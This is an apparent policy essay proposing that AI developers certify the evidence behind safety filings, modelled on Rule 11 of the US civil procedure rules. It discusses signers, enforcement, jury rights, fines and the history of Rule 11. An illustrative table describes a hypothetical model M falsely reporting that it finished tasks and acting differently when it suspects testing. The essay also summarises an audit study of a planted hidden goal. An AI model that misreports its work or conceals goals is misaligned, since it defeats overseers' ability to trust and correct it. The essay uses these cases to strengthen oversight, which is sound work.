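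In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed its warning level. Anthropic's public statement had evidence behind it, so it would probably pass Rule 11 as written. A rule for AI filings should require developers to include their privately recorded doubts in the public wording, at least when a claim is this close to a threshold.

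Redactions can also leave the public with a reviewer's opinion but little of the evidence behind it. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that the evidence for them was missing. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A regulator should therefore be able to see such evidence itself, and shouldn't treat one reviewer's interpretation as settled.

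### Rewriting an overbroad claim

Suppose a developer drafts this statement about its model M: "Model M does not deceive users. It behaves the same way in testing and in use. Our monitoring catches any exceptions. M is safe to release." The table replaces each sentence with one that an officer could certify, and adds a limit that the draft left out.

| Draft | Problem | Supportable version |
|---|---|---|
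| "Model M does not deceive users." | No set of tests covers every situation, and "deceive" is undefined | "In 1,200 simulated office tasks, reviewers found 6 (0.5%) in which M falsely reported that it had finished its work." |
| "It behaves the same way in testing and in use." | Nobody had compared the two | "In 400 tasks copied from consenting customers' real work, M made false reports in 6 (1.5%). It mentioned a possible test in 8% of the simulated tasks and 1% of the copied ones." |
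| "Our monitoring catches any exceptions." | "Any" promises perfect detection | "Staff read 5,000 randomly chosen conversations from a six-week trial and found 14 false reports. Monitoring had flagged 9 of them." |
| "M is safe to release." | It gives no reason and never expires | "We judge the risk of catastrophe from M's behaviour to be low, mainly because M failed the attack tests described in this filing. This judgement lapses on June 30, or earlier if any version of M passes those tests." |
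| (Nothing) | Readers can't tell what the developer left untested | "We did not test M on jobs lasting more than a day, or in languages other than English." |

The higher rate in the copied tasks could be a coincidence. If the true rates were equal, a gap at least this large would appear roughly one time in twenty. An officer should still base the claim on the copied tasks, because they are closer to real use and gave the worse result. With 6 false reports in 400 tasks, the true rate could be as high as about 3%.

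The date matters because evidence about a model's behavior becomes outdated. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, recommends that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding and that the finding lapse when any of them stops being true. A developer could likewise let its safety claim lapse after a major update, the addition of new tools or a serious incident.

Vishwarupe and colleagues warn that developers may keep rephrasing a claim until it passes, and that readers may not notice how much weaker it has become. They recommend publishing the original claim next to the narrower version. A regulator shown "M does not deceive users" beside "6 in 400" would easily see the difference.

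### Claims that nobody should certify yet

Some claims may be so far beyond what current methods can verify that the law should not let anyone certify them. "The model has no hidden goals" and "the model behaves the same way when nobody is watching" are good candidates. An officer could sign either after months of honest work and still have little idea whether it was true, yet the signature would encourage regulators to trust it. Greaves doubts that anyone can say what a reasonable inquiry into a generative model would be. That objection was unpersuasive for legal citations, but it is much stronger here.

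FAR.AI's *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a July meeting of nearly 200 people from AI companies, universities, governments and safety organisations, concludes that current measurements are far from adequate. Its examples include tests that use a fraction of the computing power of real deployments and benchmarks on which models now outperform the expert graders.

The main objection is that a ban might leave regulators with less information. A developer that could not certify "no hidden goals" might drop the subject, or make the claim in an interview instead. The law could keep the subject in the filing by requiring the developer to describe what it looked for, what it found and what it could not determine, all of which an officer can certify today. A ban on certifying a claim would not stop a developer from releasing the model unless the law made release depend on the certificate.

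Legislators also should not let developers mark these claims as awaiting evidence, an option Rule 11 gives litigants for factual claims that further investigation will probably support. That option makes sense when a laboratory study is due next month, but nobody knows when, or whether, a test for hidden goals will exist.

A regulator could lift the ban once a method had been shown to work on models with known flaws. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model with a hidden goal and asked four teams, none of which knew the goal, to find it. Three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. The study covered only one model with one planted goal, and a goal that arises by accident may be harder to find. If a method consistently found planted goals in many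 different models, an officer could at least certify that the developer had used it and found nothing, and state how often it misses such goals.

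## Who would sign, who would judge and how large would the penalty be?

The company and a senior officer should both sign each filing. A regulator with access to the test records should check the filings, and a court should decide any large fine. The maximum fine would have to be far higher than the states' $1 million for a first violation, because a developer can gain much more than that by releasing a model early and may well not be caught.

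A legislature could add the following clause, of about 110 words, to a law that already requires safety filings:

> By signing this filing, the developer and its responsible officer certify that, after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances, (a) the developer has evidence for every factual claim, listed in a record that predates signing; (b) the developer ran each cited test on the model version named; (c) the filing includes every assessment that the developer's framework promises, and every known result that materially contradicts a claim; and (d) the filing labels as "provisional" any claim that awaits evidence, and gives the date when that evidence is due. A developer that later learns a claim lacks support must tell the regulator within four business days and correct the filing within 21 days.

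The opening copies Rule 11's words about inquiry so that judges can use the existing cases on that wording. The meaning of a new phrase such as "adequate diligence" would be uncertain for years.

Rule 11 does not require a list of evidence, but the facts of the U.S. Supreme Court case *Cooter & Gell v. Hartmarx Corp.* (1990) show why one would help. In 1983 the law firm Cooter & Gell accused the clothing company Hartmarx of a nationwide conspiracy to limit which stores could sell its suits. The firm had telephoned salespeople in New York, Philadelphia, Baltimore and Washington, and inferred that only one store in each major American city sold the Hart, Schaffner & Marx brand. It made a similar accusation about Hickey-Freeman, another Hartmarx brand, without researching it. A list of the evidence for each claim would have shown that the lawyers had checked only four cities for the nationwide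 claim and had no evidence for the one about Hickey-Freeman.

Item (b) would let a developer rely on tests of a near-final model, as long as the developer discloses that. It would also have required Google to state which model it had tested before the Deep Think release. Item (c) is included because an AI developer has no opponent to supply the missing facts. The word "materially" excludes trivia, such as a run that stopped because a server crashed.

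The date in item (d) prevents a claim from staying provisional forever. The law should also list claims that nobody may certify or call provisional yet, such as "the model has no hidden goals". The four-day deadline comes from the advocacy group ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, which proposes the same period for reporting major changes in how much of its own research a developer has automated.

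### The company, the officer or the tester

In *Pavelic & LeFlore* (1989), the Supreme Court held that Rule 11 allowed a judge to sanction only the lawyer who had signed a paper, not the lawyer's firm. *Sanctions Under Rule 11* (Solovy, Hirsch and Simpson, 2010) explains that the 1993 amendment overruled that decision, so a judge can now sanction any lawyer, firm or party responsible for the breach.

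An AI law should make the company responsible from the start, because it has the money and the test logs and gains most from an early release. But if only the company signed, no particular person would have to ask whether the tests had taken place, and shareholders would pay the penalty.

The head of the evaluation team knows the most about the tests but seldom controls the budget, the release date or the final wording. The head might report 60 failed break-in attempts, only for a colleague to write that "the model cannot break in". If the head were the only signer, executives could blame a scientist for a decision they had made themselves, and good scientists might refuse the job.

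ARI would have every developer name an officer responsible for maintaining and carrying out its safety framework. That officer is the obvious person to sign the filing, because a senior officer can pay for more tests, change a sentence or hold back a release. The officer will know less than the testers, so the head of evaluation should first sign the internal record of the tests. The officer would still be responsible for the public claim, as Clark was for the certificate that a colleague drafted at Didion Milling.

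A company could still create a scapegoat by giving somebody an impressive title and no power. To prevent this, the law could require that the signing officer have authority to delay a release. If the chief executive overruled an officer who refused to sign, the chief executive would have to sign instead. The law should also stop the company from reimbursing an officer's fine. It should still let the company pay for the officer's lawyer, because the cost of defending against an unfounded accusation could otherwise ruin an honest officer.

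Legal privilege creates a further problem for the signer, because a developer might try to hide bad test results by sending them through its legal department. Privilege lets a company keep its confidential discussions with its lawyers secret. It should not hide the results themselves, because the Supreme Court explained in *Upjohn* (1981) that privilege protects communications with lawyers but not the underlying facts. American courts also protect documents that lawyers prepare for expected litigation, but a record that a statute requires for every filing would not normally qualify.

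Privilege could hurt an honest officer, though, because it belongs to the company. An officer who had emailed the legal department a warning about a weak test might be unable to use that email in their own defence, especially after leaving. The law should let a signer show the judge such messages in private. A developer should also have to show the regulator any evidence it relies on to defend its claim.

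### Who would notice an unsupported claim?

AI safety filings have no opposing side to search them for faults, and some are confidential. Each possible substitute has a weakness.

| Possible challenger | What they can see | Why they might act | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Confidential filings and, if the law allows, test records | It is their job | Few experts, many with ties to the companies |
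| State attorney general | Whatever a subpoena produces | Legal duty and public pressure | Usually learns of a problem after an accident or complaint |
| Outside auditor | Unredacted documents, staff and some systems | The audit contract and professional reputation | The developer usually chooses and pays the auditor |
| Whistleblower | What colleagues did or skipped | Conscience | Fear of retaliation, and often only part of the story |
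| Competitor, customer or campaign group | Public documents | Commercial or public interest | Cannot see confidential records, and may make accusations for tactical reasons |

The regulator should be the main challenger, because it can ask for the record behind a claim before anything has gone wrong. ARI notes that model tests can reveal a dangerous ability that a developer failed to act on, while inspections can reveal that the developer never ran its tests. Checking a certificate of inquiry would depend mostly on inspections. ARI would use a permanent team of government examiners, modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks.

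Using government assessors may be less ambitious than it sounds. Governments usually rely on private assessors when they have too many products to check themselves. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of a federal plan that OpenAI published in June, Khan (2026) notes that there are only about five frontier laboratories and argues that government assessors might therefore start work sooner and be more independent than private ones. Hiring them would be hard. A draft House bill implied about $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, but Khan expects it to struggle to match the companies' salaries. Most qualified recruits would also come from the companies they had to inspect, so she wants rules on conflicts of interest.

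Even a small team could make random checks. If it examined the records behind one claim in five, it would have a 20% chance of catching a developer with a single unsupported claim, without anyone having to complain. If the developer had three unsupported claims, the chance of finding at least one would be about 49%.

Auditors could do more of this work over time, but they cannot yet replace the regulator. *Frontier AI Auditing* sets out four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. They could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. An auditor today might therefore miss a test that the developer left out of its records.

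The other difficulty is that an auditor who depends on one large client for income has a reason not to upset it. ARI would send developers' fees through a fund run by the regulator, limit how much of an auditor's income could come from one developer, and rotate the auditors. Eventually, each developer would choose one auditor for each kind of risk and the government would assign another. If the two auditors' findings differed markedly, there would be a review. *Frontier AI Auditing* adds that somebody must inspect the auditors, as a national board already does for accountants.

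Khan points out that under OpenAI's plan, auditors would check whether a company had followed its own framework, but not whether its public report was complete or its redactions were justified. Better auditors would not close this gap, so she would have the company file a confidential, unredacted copy of the report with the regulator. Item (c) of the clause would give auditors and regulators something specific to check in that copy.

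The clause could also help whistleblowers. Khan warns that a law protecting employees who report "severe risks" is hard to enforce if nobody has defined a severe risk. But an employee who reports that "the filing cites a test we never ran" does not have to predict a catastrophe. Under ARI's plan, a whistleblower's report could trigger a special inspection.

Outsiders should be able to send the regulator a written challenge that identifies the sentence they doubt in a filing and explains why. The regulator would decide whether to investigate, and would explain its decision if the filing was public. If competitors could demand sanctions themselves, many would have a strong motive to read filings closely, but some would mainly want to delay a rival. Attorneys general would remain useful for cases that need subpoenas and a trial.

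### Why Rule 11 needs no jury and an AI fine might

Cooter & Gell withdrew its complaint against Hartmarx. More than three and a half years after hearing arguments about sanctions, the trial judge ordered the firm to pay $21,452.52 and its client, the discount clothing company Danik, to pay $10,701.26. The firm argued that the judge had lost the power to punish it once the lawsuit was over.

The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed. Justice O'Connor explained that a Rule 11 sanction settles a "collateral issue", whether the lawyer abused the judicial process, rather than who was right in the lawsuit. She compared it to an order for court costs or a penalty for contempt. She thought the trial judge was best placed to decide the issue because that judge knows the case and the habits of local lawyers. In *Willy v. Coastal* (1992), the Court used the same reasoning to uphold a sanction even though the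 trial court turned out to have no jurisdiction over the lawsuit.

Neither decision depended on the right to a jury, but the reasoning helps explain why judges impose these sanctions without one. They are keeping order in their own courts. A regulator that fines an AI company over a safety filing is not, because the filing is not part of a lawsuit. Even courts sometimes need a jury to impose fines. In *Bagwell* (1994), the Supreme Court held that a judge could not impose $52 million in contempt fines on a miners' union without a criminal jury trial. Most of the fines were for conduct far from the courtroom.

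The Seventh Amendment preserves the right to a jury in federal "Suits at common law" over more than $20. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the SEC could not impose civil penalties for securities fraud through its own in-house hearings. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026), the remedy was the most important factor. Civil penalties punish, and punishment was traditionally left to courts with juries. The similarity between securities fraud and common-law fraud confirmed the result.

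Congress might try to avoid *Jarkesy*'s jury requirement by punishing a poor inquiry instead of a false statement. It could argue that certifying AI tests is a new public duty with no common-law equivalent, and the Court has sometimes allowed agencies to enforce such duties without a jury. But a large fine would still be a punishment, and O'Connor compared judging a lawyer's inquiry to judging negligence, which juries have done for centuries. Congress would be taking a considerable risk if it passed a law that depended on avoiding a jury.

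Congress now has a safer model in the penalty process of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). After the FCC ordered four telephone companies to pay a total of about $196 million over their handling of customers' location data, the companies argued that they had a right to a jury. On June 4, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled against them by eight votes to one. The FCC can't force a company to pay. If a company refuses, the Justice Department must sue, and a jury can consider the evidence afresh, "as if the Commission never found any facts at all" (quoted in Faegre Drinker, 2026).

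An AI regulator could work the same way. It would inspect the test records, hear the developer's explanation and propose a fine. The developer could pay, or refuse and wait for the government to sue. To stay close to the FCC's system, Congress should bar the regulator from charging interest in the meantime or using the unpaid order against the developer in other matters.

This would slow enforcement. The Congressional Research Service expects that more companies may now refuse to pay, and the Justice Department might decline to sue because it lacks staff or has other priorities. Congress could let the AI regulator bring its own lawsuits. It might also let developers choose between a quicker agency hearing and a court, but the Supreme Court has not directly approved that design.

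The Supreme Court has never applied the Seventh Amendment to state courts, so *Jarkesy* does not control a case that California brings in its own courts. California has its own right to a jury, but its supreme court held in *Nationwide Biweekly* (2020) that the right does not cover penalties under the Unfair Competition Law. A judge would therefore normally decide the state's claims against OpenAI under that law. It is less clear who would decide a claim under SB 53.

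Jurors could probably understand a model evaluation, since they already decide, with help from expert witnesses, whether surgeons and engineers took reasonable care. Most of the clearest breaches, such as testing the wrong version, would also be simple to understand.

### Compelled speech and xAI v. Bonta

A developer might also argue that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak. American courts are fairly tolerant of laws that require factual disclosures about a product. They usually apply intermediate scrutiny, under which the government must show that the rule directly advances a substantial interest. If a law compels opinions or other noncommercial speech, courts usually apply strict scrutiny, which few laws survive.

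The main AI case so far concerns AB 2013, a California law that requires developers of publicly available generative AI to publish a summary of their training datasets. Elon Musk's xAI sued Attorney General Rob Bonta over the law in late 2025. In *xAI v. Bonta*, Simpson reports that the company called the law "a trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and objected to being made to speak. Simpson thinks the case could weaken transparency laws across the country.

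xAI has not succeeded so far. On March 4, 2026, Judge Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. AI Law Wiki's *xAI v. Bonta* reports that he applied intermediate scrutiny and thought the law would probably survive it. He also rejected the claim that California was taking xAI's property, because xAI had made only general allegations and had not shown that it had unique datasets or processes to lose. A developer that wanted to keep its safety tests secret would presumably have to be more specific.

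xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, which heard arguments on November 18. It had not published a decision by November 28, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech organisation at Columbia University, supports California. It argues that courts should be lenient towards laws that give people accurate information about commercial products.

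A climate ruling on November 9 may be a better guide to safety filings. California had passed two laws, one requiring large companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions and the other requiring them to report their financial risks from climate change. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the Ninth Circuit let California collect figures for a company's own emissions and for the energy it bought. But it held that the risk reports were probably unconstitutional, because they called for uncertain predictions and value judgements about a politically contested subject.

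The ruling also probably protects companies from having to report their suppliers' and customers' emissions. Those figures depended on other companies' data or on estimates, and the judges doubted they would be accurate enough to justify the burden.

The statement "We ran 300 attempts on this version and none succeeded" is much like a factory's report of its own emissions. "The risk of catastrophe is low" is more like the climate risk reports, because it depends on predictions about attackers and on how much danger people should accept. The model clause therefore covers only factual claims. A developer could still publish its opinion about the risk, but would have to certify the facts it gave in support.

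A state could reasonably answer that a company's opinion about the danger of its own product is more closely tied to a sale than its opinion about the climate. But *X Corp. v. Bonta* counts against this argument. According to Midpage's summary of the case, the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to a law that made social media companies report how they handled controversial categories of content. SB 53's requirement to publish summaries of catastrophic risk assessments could therefore be more vulnerable than a requirement to list tests.

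Legislators should also collect evidence that current safety filings mislead people. In the climate case, California said its laws would prevent misleading statements, but the judges found too little evidence in the record that companies routinely made such statements about climate change. For AI, legislators could point to reports that left out how testers elicited an ability or how many attempts they made.

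None of this is settled, because the Ninth Circuit was deciding only whether to block the climate laws temporarily, and its rulings do not bind federal courts in New York or Illinois.

### Correcting a claim after the model is out

Rule 11's correction window works because a lawyer can withdraw a court paper. An AI company can also withdraw a safety claim, but that doesn't stop people from using the model. If the company has let people download the model, nobody can reliably get the copies back.

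Even in court, 21 days can be too long. Solovy and colleagues describe a Michigan dispute over a yacht club's expansion where the hearing took place before the 21 days could pass. The judge refused to sanction the losing side because the yacht club had never asked for a shorter period. An AI law should set its shorter deadlines in advance.

Suppose a regulator discovers that a developer tested an early version of model M for biological weapons skills and then released a much stronger one. The regulator sends a notice that identifies the sentence in the filing and the problem with it. Within four business days, the developer must produce its record or admit that it has none. If it has no adequate record, it must treat M as though the model had failed the test, for example by blocking dangerous biology requests or limiting access to vetted users. It then has the rest of the 21 days to test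 the released version or replace the claim with one it can support. A test that needs longer could continue, but the safeguards would stay in place until it finished.

The rule would also have to settle whether a developer can avoid a fine by correcting its filing. In *Cooter & Gell*, Justice O'Connor thought that lawyers would have no reason to investigate before filing a lawsuit if they could escape punishment by withdrawing it. The 1993 amendment to Rule 11 nevertheless gave lawyers 21 days to withdraw a filing without punishment. Justice Scalia objected that people could now file reckless papers "secure in the knowledge that they have nothing to lose".

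Scalia's objection is stronger for AI, because a developer could release an untested model, profit from it and run the test only after somebody complained. A correction should therefore protect a developer that had made a reasonable inquiry and later discovered a mistake. If the developer had made no inquiry, running the missing test later should reduce the fine but not remove it. ARI would protect developers that find and correct their own errors in good faith, and would never punish one just for disclosing bad news truthfully. The same protection should apply here, or companies would have a reason not to look for mistakes.

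### The size of the fine

The economist Gary Becker set out the basic arithmetic of deterrence in 1968. If a company gains *G* from breaking a rule, has a chance *p* of being caught and pays a fine *F* when that happens, then breaking the rule does not pay as long as:

*p* × *F* ≥ *G*, or *F* ≥ *G* / *p*

In an invented example, a developer skips a month of testing and earns an extra $50 million by releasing its model early. If it has a 20% chance of being caught, the fine must be at least $250 million ($50 million divided by 0.2) to offset the expected gain. If fines are capped at $1 million, the expected fine is at most $200,000, or 0.4% of the gain.

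| Chance of being caught | Smallest fine that cancels a $50 million gain | Expected fine with a $1 million cap |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1 billion | $50,000 |
| 20% | $250 million | $200,000 |
| 50% | $100 million | $500,000 |
| 100% | $50 million | $1 million |

The gain here is only the extra profit from breaking the rule, not everything the model earns. But the cap would be too low even for some small shortcuts. If a developer saved $300,000 by skipping one test, without releasing the model any earlier, the fine would have to be $1.5 million to offset the savings at the same 20% chance.

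Better inspection is an alternative to very large fines. If random checks raised the chance of discovery from 20% to 50%, the necessary fine would fall by $150 million. The calculation also ignores other losses from being caught. If lost customers and lawsuits would cost the developer $100 million, a fine of $150 million would be enough in the original example. On the other hand, executives may discount a fine that arrives years later, perhaps after they have left.

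A fixed cap cannot suit both a small omission and a $50 million advantage. The law could instead set the maximum at five times the developer's gain, which would cancel out the expected gain if the chance of discovery were 20%, and limit judges to the amount needed for deterrence. A developer that had openly filed an inadequate record would deserve a lower multiple, because an inspector would probably have found the problem anyway. One that had deleted unfavourable runs would deserve a higher multiple than other offenders, because it had made discovery less likely. If the gain was too hard to estimate, the court could use a percentage of revenue, as the EU does for its maximum fines.

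A developer fined $250 million would probably argue that the fine was excessive under the Eighth Amendment. In *Bajakajian* (1998) the Supreme Court ruled that taking $357,144 from a traveller who had failed to report that he was carrying it out of the country was grossly disproportional to the offence. The developer could say that it too had only broken a reporting rule. The government could reasonably answer that the traveller had a legal right to take the money abroad and his silence had done little harm, whereas the developer had earned $50 million by exposing the public to an unmeasured risk. Still, a court might reject a multiple of the gain that seemed to punish one company for everyone the regulator had failed to catch.

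### Sanctions other than money

For most first breaches, the best sanction would be an order to run the missing test properly, at the developer's expense and with an outside evaluator watching. This would give the public the information it should have had. The developer should also have to publish the corrected claim next to the original. Courts traditionally issue such orders without a jury, so a regulator might get one sooner than a fine.

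Outside review suits a developer that has broken the rule before. For a year, say, an independent reviewer could check the evidence behind each of its filings before the officer signed. The developer would lose time and some control but could continue its work. However, there are few qualified reviewers.

Delaying a release is much more powerful. If a month's head start is worth $50 million, making the developer wait until it has finished the month of testing removes the whole gain. But this works only if somebody checks the record before release. If the delay were instead imposed afterwards, as a punishment on the company's next model, it would have to last about five months to have the same effect, given the same 20% chance of being caught. That could keep a useful and perhaps safe model from its users.

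Developers disagree about whether the government should have the power to block a release. Khan explains that under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would evaluate leading models before release but could not block them, and a developer could release its model if CAISI missed its deadline. She objects that the check would be weakest when CAISI was busiest, and suggests a limited extension of the deadline instead. Anthropic has proposed letting the government block or reverse a release that fails its tests. ARI would allow emergency orders to halt a release, but the orders would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend them.

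A delay for breach of the certificate should be narrower than any of these powers. It should apply only when the unsupported claim was the developer's reason for releasing the model or leaving out a safeguard, so a missing footnote about a mathematics benchmark would not justify a delay. The delay should end as soon as the developer produces adequate evidence.

The officer should face a separate penalty, because a fine that deters a company would bankrupt almost any individual. A judge could set the officer's fine according to their means. If the officer signed without making any inquiry, the judge could also bar them from certifying safety filings for several years. An officer who asked sensible questions and received false answers should face neither penalty.

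## Would the duty make developers more careful, or only less informative?

The duty would probably make developers both more careful and less informative. Federal courts enforced Rule 11 strictly between 1983 and 1993, and many lawyers reported that they investigated more before filing. Some also dropped claims or turned away clients who had a reasonable case. AI developers could similarly respond by testing more or by saying less. How much the public learned would depend largely on what the law required them to include in their filings.

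### Ten years of strict enforcement

The Federal Judicial Center, the research arm of the federal courts, studied the strict version of Rule 11 while it was still in force. Its *Special issue on Rule 11* (1991) reports a search of 55,328 civil cases in five federal districts. In 980 of them, someone had requested sanctions or a judge had raised the subject. After allowing for unfinished cases, the researchers estimated that this would happen in 2% to 3% of all cases.

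Even a rate that low could have caused an outcry, because federal courts were receiving more than 200,000 civil cases a year, and even 2% of those would be over 4,000. Berman and colleagues cite a count of at least 6,000 reported Rule 11 cases in the decade after 1983.

Judges imposed sanctions in 20% to 31% of their rulings on requests for sanctions, depending on the district, and never ruled on many other requests. The median payment to an opponent ranged from $1,000 to $3,776.

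Hess (1992), in *Rule 11 Practice in Federal and State Court*, measured the satellite litigation over sanctions in Spokane, Washington. In 1990 a typical federal judge there handled nine requests for sanctions, which together involved fifteen briefs of about four pages each and five short hearings. The burden was modest, but most of the work was wasted, since the court had granted only 17% of requests since 1984.

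The rule also produced some of the abuse it was meant to stop. In the Federal Judicial Center's national survey, which 564 judges completed, 95% of those who answered the question said at least some requests for sanctions were groundless. Half said a request usually made the opposing lawyers more hostile to each other.

In Spokane, 71% of the 41 lawyers who practised mainly in federal court said that Rule 11 had made them check the facts more before filing. Among 247 lawyers who practised mainly in state courts, under a nearly identical rule, the figure was 49%. State judges granted only 8% of requests for sanctions in 1990, compared with 29% in the federal court, so enforcement may have mattered more than wording. But only 38% of the federal-court lawyers thought the rule had reduced frivolous filings. Their group was also small, and nobody verified that they had done the extra checking.

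Kritzer and Zemans, in *Local Legal Culture and the Control of Litigation*, analysed a much larger survey from 1991, using answers from 2,421 lawyers in 11 federal districts. In the previous year, 7.7% had worked on a case that ended in sanctions. Rule 11 also affected many lawyers who were not sanctioned, since 29.7% had changed how they prepared a case because of the rule, although neither the judge nor the other side had mentioned it.

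The survey counted extra research and dropped claims together, so the 29.7% doesn't show how much of the change was an improvement. Another answer suggests that some of the change was not. Mainly because of Rule 11, 18.3% said they had turned down a client, advised against a lawsuit they thought had some merit, or advised a client to settle to avoid a suit that would be hard to defend.

### Civil rights plaintiffs

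Critics feared that strict enforcement would fall hardest on civil rights plaintiffs. These plaintiffs' lawyers often have to argue for changes in the law, and the employer or police department being sued often holds the evidence.

The Third Circuit Task Force (1989) examined every request for Rule 11 sanctions that federal trial judges in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the Virgin Islands decided in a year. The number of requests was small, but about 47% of those against civil rights plaintiffs succeeded, compared with about 8% of those against other plaintiffs.

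The Federal Judicial Center found a different pattern in its five districts.

| District | Civil rights cases with Rule 11 activity | Contract cases with Rule 11 activity | Sanction rate for civil rights plaintiffs with lawyers | Sanction rate for everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | 6.9% | 3.4% | 7% | 28% |
| District of Columbia | 3.6% | 3.5% | 12% | 22% |
| Northern Georgia | 5.6% | 2.6% | 17% | 28% |
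| Eastern Michigan | 6.3% | 2.4% | 26% | 32% |
| Western Texas | 6.7% | 3.4% | 23% | 33% |

Rule 11 disputes were more common in civil rights cases, but judges were less likely to sanction civil rights plaintiffs who had lawyers. One of the researchers, Thomas Willging, read the file of every civil rights case that led to a sanction and concluded that judges had not punished any good-faith argument for changing the law. Hess likewise found that civil rights cases not brought by prisoners made up 5% of Spokane's federal cases but 20% of its Rule 11 requests. Judges granted those requests at about the usual rate.

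Even a failed accusation can do harm, because someone has to pay a lawyer to answer it. A quarter of Spokane's federal practitioners said Rule 11 had made them less willing to bring civil rights claims.

### What went wrong, and what 1993 changed

Three features of the 1983 rule made these problems worse. A judge who found a breach had to impose a sanction, even for a minor lapse. The money went to the opponent in 70% to 93% of sanction orders, depending on the district, which gave opponents a reason to seek sanctions. And a lawyer who withdrew a bad claim could still be sanctioned for it, which discouraged withdrawals.

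The 1993 amendment reversed all three by making sanctions discretionary, directing most fines to the court and adding the correction window. *Report of a Survey of United States District Judges' Experiences and Views* (Rauma and Willging, 2005) draws on answers from 278 judges. Of those appointed before 1992, 45% said the correction window had reduced Rule 11 activity in their courts and 5% said it had increased it.

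Groundless lawsuits do not seem to have multiplied as a result. *Report of a Survey Concerning Rule 11, Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* (Shapard, Cort and colleagues, 1995) found that 68% of judges thought the problem was the same as before the amendment, 14% thought it was smaller and 9% thought it was larger.

These surveys recorded opinions, and judges seem to prefer whichever version of the rule is in force. In the 1991 study, 80% wanted to keep the strict rule. By 2005, 87% preferred the milder one, and only 5% wanted the strict one back. The surveys also can't show which of the changes helped most, because the changes all took effect on the same day.

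Some people thought the amendment had gone too far. In 1995, 37% of lawyers who mainly represented defendants wanted Rule 11 to deter groundless filings more effectively, even if that also deterred some good ones. Only 11% of plaintiffs' lawyers agreed.

Members of Congress have tried repeatedly to bring the strict version back. A bill that the House passed in 2004 would have made sanctions mandatory again, required payment of the opponent's legal fees and abolished the correction window. It would also have suspended a lawyer from a district's courts for a year after three violations there. The House passed similar bills in 2005, 2013, 2015 and 2017, but none became law. NYCLA, a New York lawyers' association, objected to a 2011 bill in its *Comments on the Proposed Lawsuit Abuse Reduction Act of 2011, H.R. 966*, because neither it nor the American Bar Association knew of any empirical evidence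 that justified the change.

### How far the lesson carries over to AI

Satellite litigation would probably be rarer under an AI version of Rule 11, because rivals could not demand sanctions themselves or collect the fines. If developers made 200 safety filings a year and the regulator challenged them as often as lawyers challenged each other in the 1980s, there would be four to six disputes a year.

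Each dispute could be far more expensive, though. Few lawyers would fight for years over $3,776, but a developer facing a $250 million fine might challenge every request for records and hire its own experts on model evaluation. The regulator could spend much of its budget on one case.

Developers that disclose the most would be most at risk of unfair treatment. Suppose each claim in a filing has a 1% chance of lacking support because of an honest slip. A short filing with 20 claims would have an 18% chance of at least one such error, while a detailed report with 200 claims would have an 87% chance. If every breach led to a fine, developers that filed more detailed reports would be fined more often. The discretion that judges regained in 1993 would therefore be even more important for AI, because a regulator with the same discretion could let a developer correct a minor slip in a good report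 without penalty.

Rule 11 has also worked less well against groundless denials, which is discouraging because the most important safety claims are negative. In the 1991 survey, 29% of judges called the rule ineffective against groundless denials, compared with 10% for groundless factual claims in a complaint. One judge thought lawyers didn't object to general denials often enough.

### The case for silence

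Some critics of SB 53 think its ban on false statements already rewards companies for saying little about catastrophic risk. A chief executive can avoid making false statements about the subject by not discussing it in interviews. A certification could make this worse by also penalizing statements that are true but poorly supported. The company's safest option might be to write "we take biological risks seriously and test our models regularly", which nobody could disprove but which gives the reader no useful information.

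Research on American securities law gives this worry some support. Jonathan Rogers and Andrew Van Buskirk (2009) studied companies that shareholders had sued over their disclosures and found that they provided less information afterwards. Marilyn Johnson, Ron Kasznik and Karen Nelson (2001) found that high-technology companies published more forecasts after Congress gave companies more protection from lawsuits over them in 1995.

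But liability can also make disclosures more informative. The 1995 law protects a forecast if the company adds meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. Karen Nelson and Adam Pritchard (2016) found that, when these warnings were voluntary, companies at greater risk of a lawsuit listed more risks, updated the wording more often and wrote more readably. They had a reason to do this because specific warnings protected them better than vague ones.

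An AI law could create the same incentive by protecting a developer that states the number of attempts, the version tested and the main doubts. It should not protect a developer that gives only a vague assurance.

The law can also limit silence by requiring developers to cover certain subjects. SB 53 already makes large developers publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, so they can't avoid the subject entirely. A stronger law could list specific questions, such as "What did you test for biological weapons skills, on which version, and with what result?" If the developer had tested nothing, an officer could honestly certify that answer, which would be embarrassing but much more useful than a general statement about the company's commitment to safety.

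This would not help with interviews and blog posts, where developers can choose their subjects. Staff might well become more guarded there, especially if a casual remark could contradict a certified filing. The public would then learn of some risks later, because researchers sometimes discuss a risk informally long before their company is ready to report it.

Labelling claims provisional would let a developer report early results without presenting them as final. In the 1995 survey by Shapard and colleagues, 79% of plaintiffs' lawyers wanted to keep the equivalent option in Rule 11, but judges were almost evenly split, with 40% wanting to keep it and 38% wanting to require evidence at the time of filing. Opponents thought it let people file first and investigate later. A developer could abuse the provisional label in the same way, but the due date in the model clause would limit that.

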